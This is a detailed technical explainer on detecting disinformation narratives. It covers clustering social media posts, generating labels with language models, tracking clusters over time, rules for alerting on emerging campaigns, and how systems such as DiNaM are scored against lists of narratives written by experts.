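HDBSCAN produces numbered groups of posts, and an analyst with 300 groups needs to know what each is about and whether it was there yesterday. Monitoring systems usually describe a cluster with a list of typical words, a sentence written by a language model, or both.

### Keywords

BERTopic picks keywords with a formula called class-based TF-IDF. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, joins all the posts in a cluster into one long document and scores each word:

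$$W_{t,c} = \text{tf}_{t,c} \cdot \log\left(1 + \frac{A}{\text{tf}_t}\right)$$

Here tf<sub>t,c</sub> is the number of times word *t* occurs in cluster *c*, tf<sub>t</sub> is the number of times it occurs in all clusters together, and *A* is the average number of words per cluster. A word scores high if it is common in the cluster and rare elsewhere. In the flooded town example, suppose that clusters average 1,000 words and that one of them contains these:

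| Word | Count in this cluster | Count in all clusters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| generators | 30 | 40 | 97.7 |
| sold | 20 | 25 | 74.3 |
| charity | 45 | 300 | 66.0 |
| the | 50 | 2,500 | 16.8 |

"The" is the most frequent word in the cluster but scores lowest because it is frequent everywhere. The top three words give a fair idea of the topic, and every keyword occurs in the posts, so none can be invented. But "generators, sold, charity" describes posts by the accusers and by the neighbour who defends the charity equally well, so the analyst needs a sentence to learn the narrative.

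### Which posts the language model reads

Most systems give the language model only a sample of each cluster. In *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026) studied misleading posts on X that combine text and images. They had a model reduce each post to a short statement of its message, clustered the statements, and gave the labelling model the 20 nearest to each cluster's centroid, which is the average position of its members. The clusters had about 50 members, so the model read roughly 40% of each. *Paid Voices vs. Public Feeds* (2026), a study of climate messages, used the five texts to which HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm, assigned the highest membership probability.

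Central posts are typical of their cluster, so they tend to give a clean label, but they are also the least likely to show that the cluster contains something else. *KletterMix* (2026), which documents a large German text collection, acknowledges a similar bias. It labelled each cluster from the 100 examples with the best translation scores, which skewed the labels towards the cleanest part of the cluster.

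The shape of a cluster can also make its centre misleading. For example, HDBSCAN can find a crescent-shaped cluster whose centroid lies in the empty space inside the curve. Grootendorst raises this objection to methods that take keywords from around the centroid, and it also applies to choosing posts that way.

Random sampling is a simple alternative. If 70 posts in a cluster of 100 accuse the charity and 30 defend it, five posts drawn at random would all be accusations about 16% of the time, but 20 would all be accusations only about 0.03% of the time. The 20 posts nearest the centroid could still all be accusations, because the posts defending the charity may all lie towards one edge of the cluster.

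A system can also show the model nearly all of a cluster's items. Marino and Giglietto (2024), in *Integrating Large Language Models in Political Discourse Studies on Social Media*, used GPT-4-turbo to label 397 clusters of news links that Italians shared on Facebook around two elections. Their prompts included 84% of a cluster's items on average, and labeling all the clusters cost $30. The items were only titles and short descriptions, but social media posts are often just as short, so cost is a weak reason to show a model only five posts.

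*Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) names clusters of training text by giving a language model texts from the cluster, along with texts from neighbouring clusters as counter-examples. The model then writes a title, a description and rules for what belongs in the cluster. In narrative monitoring, this could help the label distinguish a story that a charity stole generators from one that it delivered them late.

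### Asking for an assertion

The wording of the prompt largely determines whether the resulting label describes a topic, such as "flood relief", or a narrative. "Controversy over charity generators" doesn't specify who is accused of what. "The relief charity is stealing aid meant for flood victims" is a narrative label because it includes both a target (the charity) and an angle (theft). "The charity is too disorganised to help anyone" has the same target but a different angle, so an analyst would want to follow it separately.

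Upravitelev and colleagues prompt the model for this kind of sentence. They request one to three assertions of 10 to 20 words and rule out headlines, neutral topics and long summaries. An earlier prompt sometimes produced instructions such as "Use specific supplements, detoxes, and alternative medicines to cure diseases". The new prompt instead produced the assertion that alternative medicines and nutrients can effectively treat COVID-19 and other severe illnesses. Allowing up to three assertions is also sensible, because a model limited to one sentence cannot indicate that a cluster holds two stories.

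Borenstein and colleagues also tell the model to treat the messages as true and leave out caveats and corrections. The resulting label gives the narrative as its believers would tell it, which is what an analyst needs. But it also states the posters' view as fact, so it needs clear attribution in a report.

### A fluent label for a mixed cluster

Language models are good at finding something a set of texts has in common, even when the connection is weak. The prompt that Borenstein and colleagues used includes an example that labels claims about vaccine side effects, government control and pharmaceutical profits "Skepticism of mainstream medicine driven by distrust". This label may be right if the same people make all three claims. But it would seem just as plausible if the claims came separately from a patient reporting a rash, a libertarian opposed to mandates and a campaigner for cheaper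 drugs.

In the flooded town, suppose a cluster of 60 posts gets the label "The charity is profiting from generators donated to flood victims":

| Number of posts | What they express | Relation to the label |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | The charity sold donated generators | Support |
| 18 | Generators at the market cost too much | Unrelated |
| 16 | The charity sold only broken generators and published the accounts | Opposition |

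The label is well written and matches the largest part of the cluster, but the analyst sees a narrative with 60 posts when only 26 posts belong to it. The error also distorts the trend. If prices rise the next day and another 30 people complain about them, the accusation against the charity seems to have grown by half, although nobody has repeated it.

Some systems test for such mixtures. *Paid Voices vs. Public Feeds* gives a language model three coherent and three incoherent example clusters, then has it judge whether each new cluster is coherent before summarising it. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) summarises each cluster first, then drops it if its representative texts do not support the summary. Both tests use only representative texts, so they can miss a minority of differing texts at the edge of a cluster.

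Dropping a mixed cluster is also a problem, because it discards the 26 accusations along with everything else. It would be safer to compare every post with the label, mark it as supporting, opposing or unrelated, and count only the supporting posts. Sikosana and colleagues name clusters more cautiously. They give a cluster a title only if it has a clear and stable core, and otherwise report just its keywords.

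### How well generated labels fit

Labels usually fit in a broad sense. In *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs*, human raters reviewed 500 posts from X and 500 from Bluesky, and judged that about 90% of the Bluesky posts matched their assigned theme. Older topic models did worse. But a theme is broader than a narrative, so it is easier to match, and removing incoherent clusters before evaluation probably raised the score.

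Labels work less well for telling clusters apart. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, a language model received a list of 64 cluster labels and had to pick the right one for texts that the labelling model had not seen. It was right 56% of the time, against 1.6% for guessing. Vague labels, overlapping clusters and mistakes by the judging model could all have contributed to the errors.

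*Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) describes a similar test with human annotators. They saw the main papers and journals in a cluster and chose among four labels, three of which came from other clusters picked at random. Two annotators chose the same label for 38 of 50 botany clusters, which measures agreement rather than accuracy. Telling apart two rumours about the same charity would be harder than ruling out labels from random clusters.

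Marino and Giglietto designed a more detailed check. Their coders compared each label with at least ten items from its cluster, some near the centroid and some far from it. They considered whether the label matched the item's theme, implications, content and context, and rated the match as a misfit, a partial fit or a good fit. In their example of a partial fit, the label "Economic Challenges in the European Union" has the right theme but is too broad for a story about factory closures and unemployment in rural Italy.

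A correct label can also look wrong. One of Marino and Giglietto's clusters, labeled as being about corruption and crime in Italian politics, contained an obituary of Amedeo Matacena, a former member of parliament. The excerpt the coders saw did not mention a crime. They had to search for his name to learn that a court had convicted him of involvement with the mafia and that he had died a fugitive in Abu Dhabi. Marino and Giglietto therefore used researchers who knew Italian politics instead of the crowd workers they had first considered.

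Upravitelev and colleagues asked two annotators whether generated labels could plausibly work as disinformation narratives. Between 47% and 62% of the ratings were yes, depending on the system and the collection. The annotators weren't told how many texts each label was based on, so a yes means that the label looks like a recognisable narrative. It doesn't establish that the label describes its cluster, and the one in the mixed example above would probably pass.

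### Matching yesterday's clusters to today's

To track a narrative over time, the system must identify it again each day. Vykhopen's company ran HDBSCAN from scratch on each day's documents, so cluster 17 on Monday might correspond to cluster 4 on Tuesday or have no counterpart at all.

Systems usually match clusters from one day to the next by comparing their centroids. The system averages the embeddings in each cluster, computes the cosine similarity between each of yesterday's centroids and each of today's, and links the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. It has to use the original embeddings because UMAP produces a new layout on each run, so UMAP coordinates from different days can't be compared.

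Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and each cluster can have only one successor:

| | Today's cluster A | Today's cluster B | Today's cluster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's theft cluster | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Yesterday's power-cut cluster | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.91 |

The system links theft to A and power cuts to C. That leaves no predecessor for B, so the system counts B as new, although its similarity to yesterday's theft cluster is 0.88. Most likely the theft cluster split in two. If two clusters merge instead, one narrative seems to end and the other to surge. Sikosana and colleagues' repeated runs showed that cluster boundaries move even when the posts stay the same, so the software causes some of these apparent starts, ends and surges.

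Matching day by day also lets a narrative drift. A cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Three such steps in the same direction add up to about 78 degrees, which leaves a similarity of only 0.22 between the first and last centroids. Each daily match passed the threshold, but two different stories now share one name. Comparing each new centroid with the first one as well as the previous day's would detect this.

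BERTopic can avoid the matching problem when the period being studied is over. Grootendorst clusters all the documents once, then recalculates the keywords for each time step, using the formula above with the word counts from that step. A topic about cars can then have "Tesla" among its keywords in 2020 but not in 1990. An optional smoothing step averages each period's keyword scores with the previous period's. This makes the history easier to read but dampens sudden changes, so it suits retrospective studies better than early warning.

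Another approach starts from a fixed sentence. Inman (2025), in *Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity*, built a tool that scores each tweet by its similarity to a target narrative and plots the scores over time. Inman tested it on Donald Trump's 2020 tweets with the target "The 2020 election was stolen". Because the target stays the same, clusters cannot split or drift. But the user must already know the narrative. Embeddings also capture subject better than stance, so a tweet denying that the election was stolen can also score high.

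Hanley (2025), in *Tracking and Identifying International Propaganda and Influence Networks Online*, describes a system for about 40,000 news sites. It converts each article into an embedding, a list of numbers, and compares different portions of the lists to determine whether two articles share an event, a topic or a broader theme. In a test, its similarity scores had a correlation of 0.833 with human ratings. Separating these levels helps with tracking because an event may last two days while its theme runs for years.

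### DenStream: clusters that update as posts arrive

Streaming clustering keeps yesterday's clusters and adds today's posts to them. Vykhopen and colleagues wanted to replace HDBSCAN with this approach because HDBSCAN needs all of a day's embeddings in memory, repeats the whole calculation for every report and often needs new settings when the volume of posts changes. They tested several alternatives and preferred DenStream, which ran faster and produced clusters that human raters accepted more often.

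Cao, Ester and colleagues published DenStream in 2006. Its building block is the micro-cluster, a compact summary of posts that lie close together. The program does not keep the posts themselves. It stores their total weight and enough information about their positions to calculate a centre and a radius. For each new post, it works as follows:

- It finds the nearest core micro-cluster, meaning one whose weight has reached a set threshold. If the post fits without pushing the radius over a limit, the post joins.
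- Otherwise it tries the nearest outlier micro-cluster, one whose weight is still below the threshold. If the post fits there, it joins, and the extra weight may promote the micro-cluster to core.
- If the post fits neither, it starts an outlier micro-cluster of its own.

When the analyst asks for results, the program joins core micro-clusters that lie close together into full clusters and treats the outliers as noise. It still keeps the outlier micro-clusters, which can grow if similar posts arrive or fade if none do. HDBSCAN instead discards its noise at the end of each run.

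Old posts gradually lose weight. A post counts as 1 when it arrives and as 2<sup>−λt</sup> after *t* days, so the weight of a micro-cluster is

$$w(t) = \sum_i 2^{-\lambda (t - t_i)}$$

where *t*<sub>i</sub> is the time at which post *i* arrived. The constant *λ* sets the speed of forgetting, and a post loses half its weight every 1/*λ* days. Suppose 40 posts about the charity arrive together, *λ* is 0.25 per day and the core threshold is 10:

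| Days since the posts arrived | Weight | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | Core |
| 4 | 20 | Core |
| 8 | 10 | Core, exactly at the threshold |
| 12 | 5 | Outlier |

Without new posts, the micro-cluster loses its core status just after day eight. If 12 more people repeat the accusation on day six, its weight on day eight is 18.5, and it stays core until about halfway through day eleven.

The same arithmetic shows which slow campaigns the method can catch. With these settings, a steady flow of *n* posts a day builds up to a weight of about 6.3*n*. A campaign of two posts a day crosses the threshold on the tenth day, but a system that clusters each day separately with a minimum of ten posts would never find it. A campaign of one post a day levels off at 6.3 and never becomes core. Raising *λ* keeps the list more current but misses more slow campaigns. If *λ* is 1, each post loses half its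 weight in a day, and a campaign needs five posts a day to reach the threshold.

These figures assume that all the posts fall into one micro-cluster. Near-copies are likely to do so, given the limit on the radius, but 40 different anecdotes about the charity might spread over five micro-clusters with a weight of 8 each, none of which would be core, so varied wording helps a campaign here as well.

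DenStream also needs earlier documents to start from. Vykhopen and colleagues gave it 68,917 documents from six days, then tested it on the seventh. Its clusters persist, so they don't have to be matched from day to day, but a cluster can still move slowly towards a different story as it takes in new posts. Vykhopen and colleagues note that the method is more complicated to run because it involves managing the life cycle of micro-clusters and choosing the decay rate.

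### What "emerging" can mean

A monitoring system can label a narrative as emerging because its cluster is new, is growing fast, or has reached new platforms or languages.

The simplest rule is to send an alert for each new cluster, but whether a cluster counts as new depends on how it is matched to earlier ones. A cluster that splits produces a false alarm, as B did above, and so does an old story that returns after DenStream has dropped its cluster. The system misses an alert when a campaign attaches a new accusation to an old grievance and the posts join the existing cluster, which is probably common. Upravitelev and colleagues point out that disinformation narratives usually build on earlier ones, as COVID-19 narratives did on a long tradition of opposition to vaccines, and they leave open when a narrative should count as new.

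Growth is easier to measure, but small numbers make it unreliable. Suppose a system follows 300 narratives that each average two posts a day, and flags any that reach six. If posts arrive independently, a narrative will reach six by chance on about 1.7% of days, so the analyst gets about five false alarms a day. A narrative that averages 20 posts a day would almost never triple by chance. Real posts come in bursts, which makes false alarms more common. Setting a minimum size removes most of them, but also hides the early stages of real campaigns. A campaign that posts at a constant rate never triggers a growth rule once it is part of the average.

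The same complex narrative can appear on X and TikTok simultaneously without coordination. A press agency story or a popular video can reach both platforms within minutes, and people who have never met will repeat the same details because they saw the same source. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore seems too confident when it calls such simultaneous sharing a strong signal of inauthentic coordination. This signal also misses campaigns that stay on one platform. If the encoder handles a language poorly, translated posts form a separate cluster and the spread goes unnoticed.

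Breaking news meets all three definitions at once. When a dam fails above the flooded town, new clusters form, old ones grow tenfold and the story appears in several languages within the hour. One correction is to measure a narrative's share of its topic. Suppose 10 of 200 flood posts accuse the charity of theft on a normal day, and 100 of 2,000 do after the dam fails. The count has grown tenfold, but the share is still 5%, so a rule based on shares would not raise an alert.

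However, the correction can make a campaign harder to detect. If the contractor's accounts add 40 posts that day, the share rises only to 6.9%, and an alert that requires the share to double would miss them. On a normal day, the same 40 posts would raise the share from 5% to about 21%.

Tests on past events can make early warning look easier than it is. Upravitelev and colleagues note that the training data of a language model trained after 2020 may already include the main COVID-19 narratives and how they developed. If the model labels a small cluster from early 2020 with a narrative that later became famous, the label may reflect hindsight. A fair test would use a model whose training data ends before the event.

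### Rules for choosing what the analyst sees

Vykhopen and colleagues' system filters clusters by content, keeping only those that a language model classifies as narratives. This removes advertisements and weather reports but doesn't account for whether a narrative is growing, so a complaint that has circulated for months can pass as easily as one that started this morning.

Inman's narrative tool instead keeps tweets whose similarity to a target narrative passes a threshold, clusters them and uses a model to describe the dominant narratives in each cluster. This is more like a watch list than a search for unknown campaigns. Inman reports that a project by Kennedy and colleagues needed 112 researchers to compile and check 456 disinformation narratives, and still relied on keyword searches to find them among more than 30 million tweets.

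A rule for detecting growth would have to combine several conditions. For example, it could flag a narrative that has at least 20 supporting posts today, three times its daily average for the past week, and twice its usual share of posts on the topic. The minimum reduces false alerts from chance changes in small counts, the comparison with the past week detects growth, and the share condition discounts growth caused by breaking news that raises the whole topic. But each condition also excludes some campaigns, and the best thresholds depend on how many alerts the analyst can read. A team that can check ten narratives a day could rank them by growth and read the top ten, though a small campaign would then drop off the list on a busy news day.

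### From a rising narrative to a suspected campaign

Inman divides the study of disinformation into questions of what is spreading, who spreads it, when and where, why, and with what effect. Clustering and labelling address what is spreading, and timestamps add when. Whether the activity is a campaign depends on who is behind it and why. Borenstein and colleagues left intent out of their classification of misleading posts because annotators cannot judge it reliably from content alone.

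After grouping the articles, Hanley's system estimates each one's stance towards its topic, so that it does not count sites attacking vaccines together with sites defending them. If one site repeatedly carries the same stories shortly after another, an algorithm called NETINF infers a link between them. In earlier work on anti-vaccine articles, Hanley used a network inferred this way to identify the most influential sites, including childrenshealthdefense.org.

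An inferred link means one site tends to publish after another. The second site may be copying the first, both may follow a third, or the second may have a slower newsroom. To decide whether a pattern is too regular for independent accounts, analysts need a null model, a statistical description of how accounts would behave without coordinating.

For the theft rumour, an analyst would start by checking who posted first and when. Suppose the earliest 12 posts came from accounts opened in the same week, 9 linked to the same obscure website, and all appeared two hours before the local paper ran the story. The timing rules out the paper as the source, and the analyst can look up who owns the website. The new accounts are weaker evidence, because residents may have joined the platform that week to get news about the flood. The case for a campaign becomes much stronger if the website belongs to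 the rival contractor, but if it belongs to a resident who photographed the market stall, the people who posted may simply have believed the photograph.

A successful campaign also attracts people who have nothing to do with it. Inman quotes the political scientist Thomas Rid, who wrote that engineered effects were "very difficult to isolate from organic developments". By the time the theft narrative has grown enough to trigger an alert, 400 angry residents may be posting alongside the contractor's 12 accounts. The posts nearest the centroid will then mostly come from residents, so the analyst has to go back to the earliest posts. A label written from the 20 most typical posts may not reflect those early posts at all.

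## Tests against narratives listed by experts

Researchers can test a narrative monitoring system by running it on texts whose narratives experts have already listed, then measuring coverage, which is how many of the listed narratives appear among the system's labels. The lists don't record when each narrative first appeared or which accounts spread it, so even a perfect match can't show that the system would have detected a narrative early or that anyone coordinated it.

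### How experts make a list

Nikolaidis and colleagues based the narrative list for PolyNarrative, the collection of labelled news articles, on two existing lists, one of pro-Russian narratives and one of climate change denial. Media analysts then added, split, reworded and merged entries, producing 38 narrow narratives about the war in Ukraine and 36 about climate, grouped under 21 broad ones. Most entries are claims, such as "Renewable energy is dangerous". Where the arguments were too varied for a single claim, the analysts used a description closer to a topic, such as "Criticism of institutions and authorities".

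Two annotators then marked the narratives in each paragraph of the articles. Their agreement was 0.571 for the broad narratives and 0.480 for the narrow ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Both scores are below the usual minimum of 0.667. The annotators often confused "Ukraine is a puppet of the West" with an entry about the West caring only for its own interests. The guidelines eventually included a rule to choose the first when Ukraine was the subject and the second when the West was. A system shouldn't lose much credit for confusing the two, since trained readers needed a rule to separate them.

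Nikolaidis and colleagues stress that their list is incomplete and over-represents what interests analysts at Western institutions. The articles have the same bias because the team ranked candidates partly by how well they matched key phrases from the list, so an article with an unlisted narrative was less likely to be included. This makes the collection an easier test than an unfiltered news stream.

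Lists also go out of date. In *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels*, Vistak, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) applied a list of 26 broad and 360 narrow pro-Russian narratives to Telegram messages from December 2024 to February 2026. The Ukrainian fact-checking organisation VoxCheck had compiled the list in 2022 and 2023. In a sample of only 412 messages, annotators found 20 narrow narratives that weren't on the list, which formed six new broad categories. A system that reproduced the old list perfectly would have missed all of them.

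### Scoring the match

Generated labels rarely use the same words as the experts, so researchers embed both sets of sentences and compare them by cosine similarity. Imagine that experts in the flooded town listed three narratives and a system generated three labels:

| Expert narrative | "The charity sells donated goods" | "The charity's managers are getting rich" | "The town hall ignored flood warnings" |
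|---|---|---|---|
| The charity is robbing the flood victims | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The mayor let the town flood | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Foreign aid workers are spies | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The Weighted Chamfer Distance turns each similarity into a distance by subtracting it from 1. Let *a*<sub>i</sub> be the distance from expert narrative *i* to its nearest label, and *b*<sub>j</sub> the distance from label *j* to its nearest expert narrative. With *m* expert narratives and *n* labels, the score is the average of all these distances:

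$$\frac{(a_1 + \dots + a_m) + (b_1 + \dots + b_n)}{m+n}$$

The expert narratives are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 from their nearest labels, and the labels are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from their nearest expert narratives. The average of these six distances is 0.25, and a lower average is better.

One-to-one matching, also called Hungarian matching after the algorithm that computes it, pairs each label with at most one expert narrative and chooses the pairs with the highest total similarity. Pairing the charity narrative with its best label, at 0.9, would leave the spy narrative with 0.3, for a total of 1.9. Pairing the charity narrative with its second-best label instead leaves the best one for the spy narrative and raises the total to 2.0. The score is the average similarity of the chosen pairs, here 0.67, and higher is better.

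A third measure, collapse, comes closer than the other two to showing that the system missed the spy narrative altogether. It is the number of expert narratives minus the number of different labels that are nearest to them. Here the spy and charity narratives share a nearest label, so the collapse is 1.

Extra labels also affect the two measures differently. If the system adds the label "Generators cost twice as much as last year", whose highest similarity to any expert narrative is 0.4, the Weighted Chamfer Distance worsens from 0.25 to 0.30. The one-to-one score stays at 0.67 because the new label is not matched to any expert narrative. A system that produces hundreds of labels therefore tends to do worse on the Weighted Chamfer Distance and better on the one-to-one score, even if it finds the same narratives.

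### DiNaM and its score of 0.73

Sosnowski and colleagues brought the Weighted Chamfer Distance into this field to test DiNaM, a system that mines narratives from fact-checking articles. They collected 10,493 articles from 14 organisations affiliated with the European Digital Media Observatory. They then used a language model to select the roughly 9,600 articles in which every checked claim was false and extract 12,286 false claims from them.

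Extracting false claims is difficult because models tend to mix the correction into the claim. For example, the false claim "Images show Pope Francis in a puffy, bright white coat" became a true one beginning "AI-generated images show." DiNaM has the model check each extracted claim against the article and try again if the check fails.

UMAP and HDBSCAN then sorted the claims into 122 clusters, and a language model wrote a narrative of at most 15 words for each. Sosnowski and colleagues compared these labels with about 200 narratives that experts had written. They ran the same comparison for Relatio and CaNarEx, two older methods that build narratives out of who did what to whom in each sentence:

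| Method | Score from whole articles | Score from extracted false claims |
|---|---|---|
| DiNaM | 0.73 | – |
| Relatio | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| CaNarEx | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The 0.73 is almost certainly an average similarity, equivalent to a distance of 0.27. Sosnowski and colleagues define the measure as a distance, which would make DiNaM the worst of the three, but they treat higher scores as better throughout and compared narratives by cosine similarity. Their examples also fit this reading. For the expert narrative that COVID-19 vaccines are dangerous or lethal, the nearest DiNaM label is that the vaccines cause many deaths, while the nearest one that CaNarEx drew from the articles is that vaccines are safe.

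DiNaM also came out ahead in a later re-run. In *From Repetition to Recognition*, Upravitelev and colleagues rebuilt DiNaM, ran it on its own data and reported the measure as a distance, so lower is better. DiNaM scored 0.413 and a baseline inspired by Relatio scored 0.496. A distance of 0.413 is a similarity of only 0.587, well below 0.73, but the re-run used a different encoder and language model, and encoders give different similarity scores to the same pair of sentences.

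The usable range of the scale is also much narrower than it appears. CaNarEx averaged 0.55 on the articles, even though one of its nearest matches for the narrative that climate change isn't real was a sentence about there being no evidence "that the news is true". DiNaM's 0.73 should therefore be compared with 0.55 rather than with zero. DiNaM is clearly ahead, but its score doesn't mean that it found 73% of the narratives.

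Sosnowski and colleagues also split the articles into three parts by source and ran DiNaM on each. The scores were 0.71, 0.72 and 0.72, which they take as evidence that the method works across different sources. But a third of the articles presumably yields fewer clusters than the full set, so another possible explanation is that missing narratives barely affect the measure.

Fact-checkers had already picked out the false claims before DiNaM started, and the experts had also written their list from fact-checking articles. A harder test used 4,202 articles about the invasion of Ukraine from Sputnik, a pro-Kremlin outlet, and skipped the two steps that need fact-checks. DiNaM scored 0.67, against 0.62 for Relatio and 0.61 for CaNarEx, losing most of its earlier lead.

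Relying on fact-checks also delays detection. DiNaM's minimum cluster size was 25, so it can't detect a narrative until fact-checkers have published enough articles to yield 25 similar false claims. Sosnowski and colleagues accept that this may limit real-time use. Their charts show narratives about masks in 2020 and vaccines in 2021, as expected, but they can't show whether DiNaM would have found either before an analyst did.

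### Recovery, mining and discovery

A system can do well on one list because its settings happen to suit that list. Upravitelev and colleagues therefore propose three separate tests:

- Recovery compares the labels with the list that experts made for the same collection of texts. It is a basic sanity check.
- Mining compares them with a list that other experts made independently.
- Discovery uses no list for scoring. People judge whether each label is a recognisable disinformation narrative and whether the existing lists already cover it.

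In one example from an earlier study by Upravitelev and colleagues, a language model that had not seen any narrative labels summarised a group of climate texts as arguing that more carbon dioxide and slight warming "may be harmless or even beneficial". This summary closely matches an entry in the experts' list.

The newer study covers seven collections. For narrative mining, it compares the collections' labels mainly with the 170 narratives in EU DisinfoTest, the source of DiNaM's expert list.

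| Collection | Texts | Listed narratives | Texts with no listed narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARDS: climate blogs and think-tank articles | 28,945 | 27 | 69% |
| Climate Obstruction: oil and gas advertisements | 1,330 | 7 | 26% |
| COVID Conspiracy: German Telegram messages | 1,099 | 14 | 53% |
| HALT-PROP: Lithuanian news | 1,000 | 11 | 16% |
| Narrative Media Framing: English news | 100 | 17 | 0% |
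| PolyNarrative: news in five languages | 1,892 | 74 | 19% |
| UKElectionNarratives: social media posts | 974 | 32 | 0% |

In most of these collections, the majority of texts carry a listed narrative. The proportion is much lower in a live stream such as Telegram's, so a larger share of the labels would be false alarms.

Upravitelev and colleagues compared two ways of grouping texts. The first uses a language model to extract claims, then clusters them with UMAP and HDBSCAN, much as DiNaM does. The second uses a language model to break each text into short statements and note the people, things and ideas in them, then builds a network by linking statements that share these. The Leiden algorithm then divides the network into communities, which are groups with more internal links than chance would produce. In both methods, a language model writes the labels.

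They also tried a version of each in which the model first reads every text in four roles: investigative journalist, political scientist, conspiracy researcher and fact-checker. A simple baseline used no language model and took its labels directly from subject, verb and object. These are the recovery results on PolyNarrative:

| System | Labels | Weighted Chamfer Distance (lower is better) | One-to-one similarity (higher is better) | Collapse, out of 74 |
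|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without a language model | 182 | 0.464 | 0.553 | 45 |
| Clustering | 141 | 0.463 | 0.516 | 45 |
| Graph | 824 | 0.495 | 0.576 | 22 |
| Clustering, four roles | 231 | 0.449 | 0.546 | 40 |
| Graph, four roles | 392 | 0.462 | 0.577 | 19 |

The pattern was similar across the seven collections and both versions. Clustering had the better distance in 13 of 14 comparisons, while the graph had the better one-to-one similarity in 12 and never had the higher collapse. Much of this follows from the number of labels, as in the flood example, so these results don't show that clustering is more precise or that graphs cover more. The comparison is cleanest for the four-role systems because they start from the same claims. The other two systems also split the texts into different kinds of pieces.

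The baseline's result casts more doubt on the measures. Its parser was built for English, but PolyNarrative is in five languages. A language model that later sorted the labels by topic classed 87% of the baseline's labels as meaningless. Yet the baseline matched the clustering system on distance and collapse and beat it on one-to-one similarity. A small gap in these scores is therefore poor evidence that one system produces better narratives than another.

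### A topic that vanished

PolyNarrative covers two subjects, the war in Ukraine and climate change, in about equal numbers of listed narratives. While reviewing labels from the four-role clustering system, the annotators noticed that nearly all of them were about the war. Upravitelev and colleagues then varied HDBSCAN's settings. For the plain clustering system, the results were:

| Minimum cluster size | Neighbour count | Labels | About Ukraine | About climate | Distance from the expert list |
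|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (DiNaM's setting) | 20 | 141 | 83.0% | 2.1% | 0.384 |
| 15 | 10 | 332 | 52.1% | 33.7% | 0.390 |
| 10 | 5 | 566 | 53.4% | 30.4% | 0.390 |
| 5 | 2 | 1,300 | 52.1% | 29.5% | 0.394 |
| 2 | 1 | 4,069 | 55.8% | 27.3% | 0.394 |

At the default setting, only three of the 141 labels were about climate. The collection included climate texts, but HDBSCAN had classed their claims as noise before they reached the language model. The four-role version showed the same pattern, with 1.7% of labels about climate at the default and 25% to 27% at smaller minimum cluster sizes. Upravitelev and colleagues attribute this to the minimum cluster size. However, they lowered the neighbour count at the same time, which also affects whether sparse groups are classed as noise, so the two effects can't be separated.

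The default came from DiNaM, where Sosnowski and colleagues chose it because it gave the most compact, well-separated clusters of fact-checked claims. It would not necessarily suit a different collection.

The Weighted Chamfer Distance was best at the setting that lost the climate narratives. With 141 labels and 74 expert narratives, it averages 215 distances, and only 36 of them belong to climate narratives on the expert list. The many labels about Ukraine lie close to the expert entries about Ukraine and keep the average low. Collapse rose from 34 to 51 between the second row and the first, but it doesn't identify which narratives are missing, so people had to read the labels to see that a whole subject was gone.

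(The distance for the 141 labels is 0.384 here and 0.463 in the earlier comparison, probably because the two calculations used different encoders.)

The graph systems kept both subjects. At the default setting, 38% of the plain version's labels were about Ukraine and 29% about climate, and neither share fell below 19.7% at any setting for either version. This result comes from one collection with two main subjects and may not carry over to others. But it is worrying for anyone looking for campaigns, because a campaign about vaccines or a local election is a minority subject during a war, and a clustering system could drop it without any sign in the output.

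Reducing the minimum size to 15 recovered the climate narrative but added 191 labels, which a team could read for an archive of this size. Reducing it to 2 produced 4,069 labels, which Upravitelev and colleagues considered too many for people to review.

### Narratives from a single claim

The graph systems also produced many labels from communities containing only one claim. These made up 30% of the four-role system's labels on the oil and gas advertisements and 38% on PolyNarrative, and 62% of the plain graph system's labels on PolyNarrative. When the algorithm can't merge a claim with any other, the claim stays in a community of its own, and the language model still labels it. HDBSCAN treats such a claim as noise, even with a minimum cluster size of 2, because a cluster would still need a second, similar claim.

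Whether these labels count as narratives depends on the definition. Sosnowski and colleagues require repetition, so a single instance cannot establish a narrative. Upravitelev and colleagues require only that a label be general enough to cover further texts, whether or not the collection contains any. Their annotators accepted some of these labels without knowing how many texts supported them. The researchers think the annotators recognised the narratives from news and disinformation they had seen elsewhere, so the repetition had happened outside the collection. The researchers also admit that the labels may simply have sounded plausible.

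Annotators reportedly confirmed many single-claim labels, but few met the strictest test, which required both annotators to agree that a label was a disinformation narrative on one of the collection's subjects and was missing from the experts' lists. For the advertisements, 14 labels met this test, 2 of them from single claims. For PolyNarrative, 22 labels met it, 6 of them from single claims. In both collections, single-claim labels made up a smaller share of the labels that met the test than of the output as a whole.

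The number of single-claim labels was stable across three full runs on PolyNarrative (140, 150 and 159), but the reported figures don't show whether the same claims ended up alone each time. Such a label could be the first trace of a campaign or one writer's remark that a language model overgeneralized. An analyst can't tell which from one text, so it makes sense to use the label as a search query to check whether other channels are spreading the same message.

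### What the annotators accepted

For the discovery test, two annotators read every label from the four-role systems on two collections. They first decided whether it could plausibly work as a disinformation narrative. If so, they compared it with the four most similar entries from two expert lists and chose a match, "in the collection's subject area but not listed", or "outside the subject area". The percentages below combine both annotators' answers:

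| Collection and system | Labels | Accepted as a disinformation narrative | Accepted, on subject but unlisted | Accepted, outside the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements, clustering | 186 | 62.1% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Advertisements, graph | 232 | 55.0% | 16.4% | 1.9% |
| PolyNarrative, clustering | 231 | 59.5% | 22.5% | 8.7% |
| PolyNarrative, graph | 392 | 47.3% | 12.5% | 8.6% |

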